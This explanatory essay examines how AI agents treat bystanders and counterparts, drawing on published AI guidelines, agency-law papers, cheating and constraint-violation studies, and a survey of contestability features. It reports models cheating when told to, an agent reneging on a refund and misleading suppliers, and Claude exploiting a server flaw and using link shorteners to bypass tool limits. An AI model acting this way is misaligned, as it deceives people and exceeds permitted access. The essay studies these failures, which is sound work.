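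Two additions favour outsiders. One, at root level, requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule is clearly useful, since Hugging Face was damaged during such a task. Mowshowitz wondered why it mentions only side effects, since a deliberate break-in is just as real. The other addition bars models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This is Locke's premise about transferring power, applied to chains of agents. For example, an agent that may not read a stranger's messages may not have a second agent read them either.

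An agent following Claude's constitution would mostly defend harm to an outsider as proportionate, while one following the Model Spec would be more likely to cite its instructions and show that they broke no higher rule. An outsider can check the second defence more easily, because it is fairly clear whether a rule forbade something. But an outsider harmed in a way the rules don't cover would do better with an agent that had weighed the harm. Neither document treats the principal's agreement as enough to justify serious harm to someone else.

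### Favouring the user too much

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, defines alignment in terms of four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which includes outsiders. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them over another, so doing what its user wants, which people often call alignment, is not enough. It may serve its developer at the user's expense, for example by encouraging people to spend more time with it than is good for them. It may also serve its user at society's expense, in which case the user may have no complaint.

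On this account, the agent that books the five o'clock van could be misaligned even though it did exactly what the householder asked. The account also covers the opposite failure, in which an assistant restricts its user too much for the sake of society.

The framework is less helpful about small groups of bystanders because it treats society as a single party. Society may well gain from vans that use empty roads at dawn, even though ten people on one street are worse off. To tell whether the agent has disproportionately favoured the householder, one has to compare the householder with each neighbour, as Scanlon would, rather than with society as a whole.

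In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai approached the problem through agency law. They argued that computer scientists have thought hard about getting an agent to do what its principal wants and no more, but much less about loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with, both of which are central to agency law. Disclosure is one example. A human agent who makes a contract without revealing that there is a principal is normally personally bound by it, because the other side thought it was dealing with the agent alone. A shopping agent that passes for an ordinary customer leaves the shop similarly mistaken about whom it is dealing with, so developers could build in a duty to disclose.

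In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Desai and Riedl pointed out that an agent usually acts through other companies' software, which gives those companies ways to control it. For example, a bank's payment system can refuse a transfer that lacks a confirmation, whatever the agent's model was trained to do. Desai and Riedl also wanted agents designed so that users can stop or correct them, and insisted that humans remain responsible for what agents do.

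These are good proposals for counterparts. But in agency law a "third party" is usually someone the agent does business with, and disclosure to the haulier doesn't help anybody asleep next door. The point about software has the same limit, since a bank can reject an agent's request but the people living on a street have no similar way to refuse a delivery. A council could narrow the gap by publishing its limits on early deliveries in a form that hauliers' booking systems check automatically. The council could then refuse deliveries on the neighbours' behalf, much as the bank refuses requests.

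### People who ask machines to cheat

Developers' instructions are useful only if models follow them when a principal wants something else. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis and co-authors, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with small sums of money in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

Their main task was a familiar test of honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll and reports it, and a higher report earns more money. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Those who delegated had different ways of telling the machine what to do:

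- They could write rules, such as "if the die shows two, report two".
- They could choose which past reports the machine would learn from, ranging from honest ones to dishonest ones.
- They could set a dial between accuracy and profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% when they had to write rules, and to between 12% and 16% when they only set the dial. To cheat by writing rules, participants had to spell out the lie, as in "if the die shows two, report six". With the dial, they could choose profit and leave the details to the machine. Most people use agents more like the dial, as did the householder, who never told the agent to wake the neighbours.

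Other studies in the series tested the agents' behaviour. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either a person or a language model carried them out. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But when asked to cheat as much as possible, human agents did so roughly 25% to 40% of the time, while the language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so roughly 60% to 95% of the time.

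Many human agents acted as a check on the principal, while the models mostly did not. When the researchers added warnings to the models' instructions, general appeals to ethics had little effect. An explicit prohibition that named the form of cheating worked best, but it did not eliminate the cheating in most models. That is discouraging for bystanders, because a developer can't write a specific prohibition for every way an agent might harm a stranger.

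In the die-roll task, the researchers paid for any lying, and they had designed the game expecting some people to lie, so they were hardly bystanders. The studies also included a tax game, in which participants declared income and the tax went to a charity. The charity is a better stand-in for a bystander because it took no part in the game and received less each time someone under-reported. Still, a few pence less for a large charity is an abstract harm, and both human and AI agents might be more reluctant to hurt a person they could picture. The models in these studies are also several generations old, so the results are better evidence about how people delegate than about how current models respond.

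### Tests with more at stake

Later tests use agents that work through many steps towards a business target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Miles Li and co-authors, December 2025) has 40 scenarios in which an agent can hit a performance target more easily by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each scenario, the agent is instructed to achieve the result, and in the other, it is only under pressure from the target. Comparing the two helps to separate obedience from misconduct that the agent comes up with itself.

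In one study of 12 AI models, the rate at which models broke constraints ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the models had rates between 30% and 50%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Models often took an action and then judged it unethical when asked about it separately, so ignorance of what outsiders are owed doesn't always explain the failure. For example, an agent that schedules lorries and falsifies drivers' rest records to meet a delivery target may still be able to explain why tired drivers endanger other people on the road.

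The lowest score is encouraging because it shows that a model can do this kind of work under pressure and nearly always keep to the constraints. But the benchmark combines many kinds of violation into one score, which doesn't show how often the victim was someone outside the business. A falsified report, for example, may mainly deceive the agent's own employer.

In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, published the results of a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business for a year. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it made more money than earlier models had. It also promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an out-of-date snack and then decided not to pay, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. Both actions break the honesty rule in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic had published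 a month before. There were signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it might have treated a real customer better. But it might also mistake a real customer for a simulated one, which is a good reason for OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real.

The customer and the suppliers had chosen to deal with the business, so they were counterparts. A better test of how an agent treats bystanders would keep the task and the saving the same and change only who is harmed. An agent could book the same delivery a thousand times to a farmhouse with nobody nearby and a thousand times to a terraced street. If it chose five o'clock equally often in both places, it would be giving the neighbours no weight. Another version could mention the sleeping neighbours in the instructions. If the agent changed its choice only in that version, it would be willing to consider outsiders but bad at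 noticing them, and a developer would need to fix that differently from indifference.

### Claude on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching pages.

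Anthropic reported that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considered them much less serious than the break-ins during its security tests. It may well be right about the damage. But an organisation that charges for data has refused free access to it, and as with Rob Pike's email, a small loss is still a small wrong. Cases that a company found in its own records also can't show how often such things happen elsewhere.

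Anthropic notified each government agency involved, which let them check their systems and object. They could hardly have done so without notice, because a form that an AI agent submits looks much like any other.

### A way to complain

Few outsiders can count on a notice like that. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers. The rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document showed certain features of a system clearly or partially, or left them unclear or absent.

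| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Nearly half the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but only one clearly described how a person could challenge an agent's action and have it reviewed. That document covered the design of contestable AI in general, not a working agent. One document counted as "not applicable" for the check and one for repair.

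These figures measure only what public documents describe, so they don't show how many systems lack such features. A company may have a complaints process that it never described, and researchers writing about browsing skills have little reason to discuss refunds. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, so the sample isn't representative, and one person did the main coding without a second coder. The standard was also strict, so a feedback form with no documented review behind it did not count as a clear way to contest an action. The large number of partial entries suggests that many developers had thought about these problems but hadn't explained what would happen.

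Still, the pattern is what one would expect if developers write mainly for their agents' users. A log of every step helps an engineer find a fault, but it doesn't help an outsider who has never seen it and doesn't know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who needs a remedy may not be the person who authorised the agent, so controls built around the user are incomplete.

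Suppose a woman asks an airline's agent to cancel "the booking", meaning only her own seat, and the agent takes this to include her colleague's seat. If the agent only asks "shall I proceed?" before cancelling, she won't notice the mistake. A better confirmation screen would name every traveller affected. The agent would still be asking for her approval and not his, so the airline would also have to establish that she was entitled to cancel his seat.

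Many systems retry a failed task, but if an agent cancels a passenger's seat by mistake, cancelling again cannot restore it. Shi and DiFranzo therefore did not count retrying as repair. If the flight is now full, the passenger needs compensation or a seat on another plane, and he can't ask for either until he learns that something happened.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest that someone in his position needs to know what the agent did to him, on what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected, and needs a reference number that links his complaint to the airline's record. He does not need the whole log, which might contain his colleague's messages and payment details. A short email with those facts, sent when the agent cancelled his seat, would reach him while he could still get it back.
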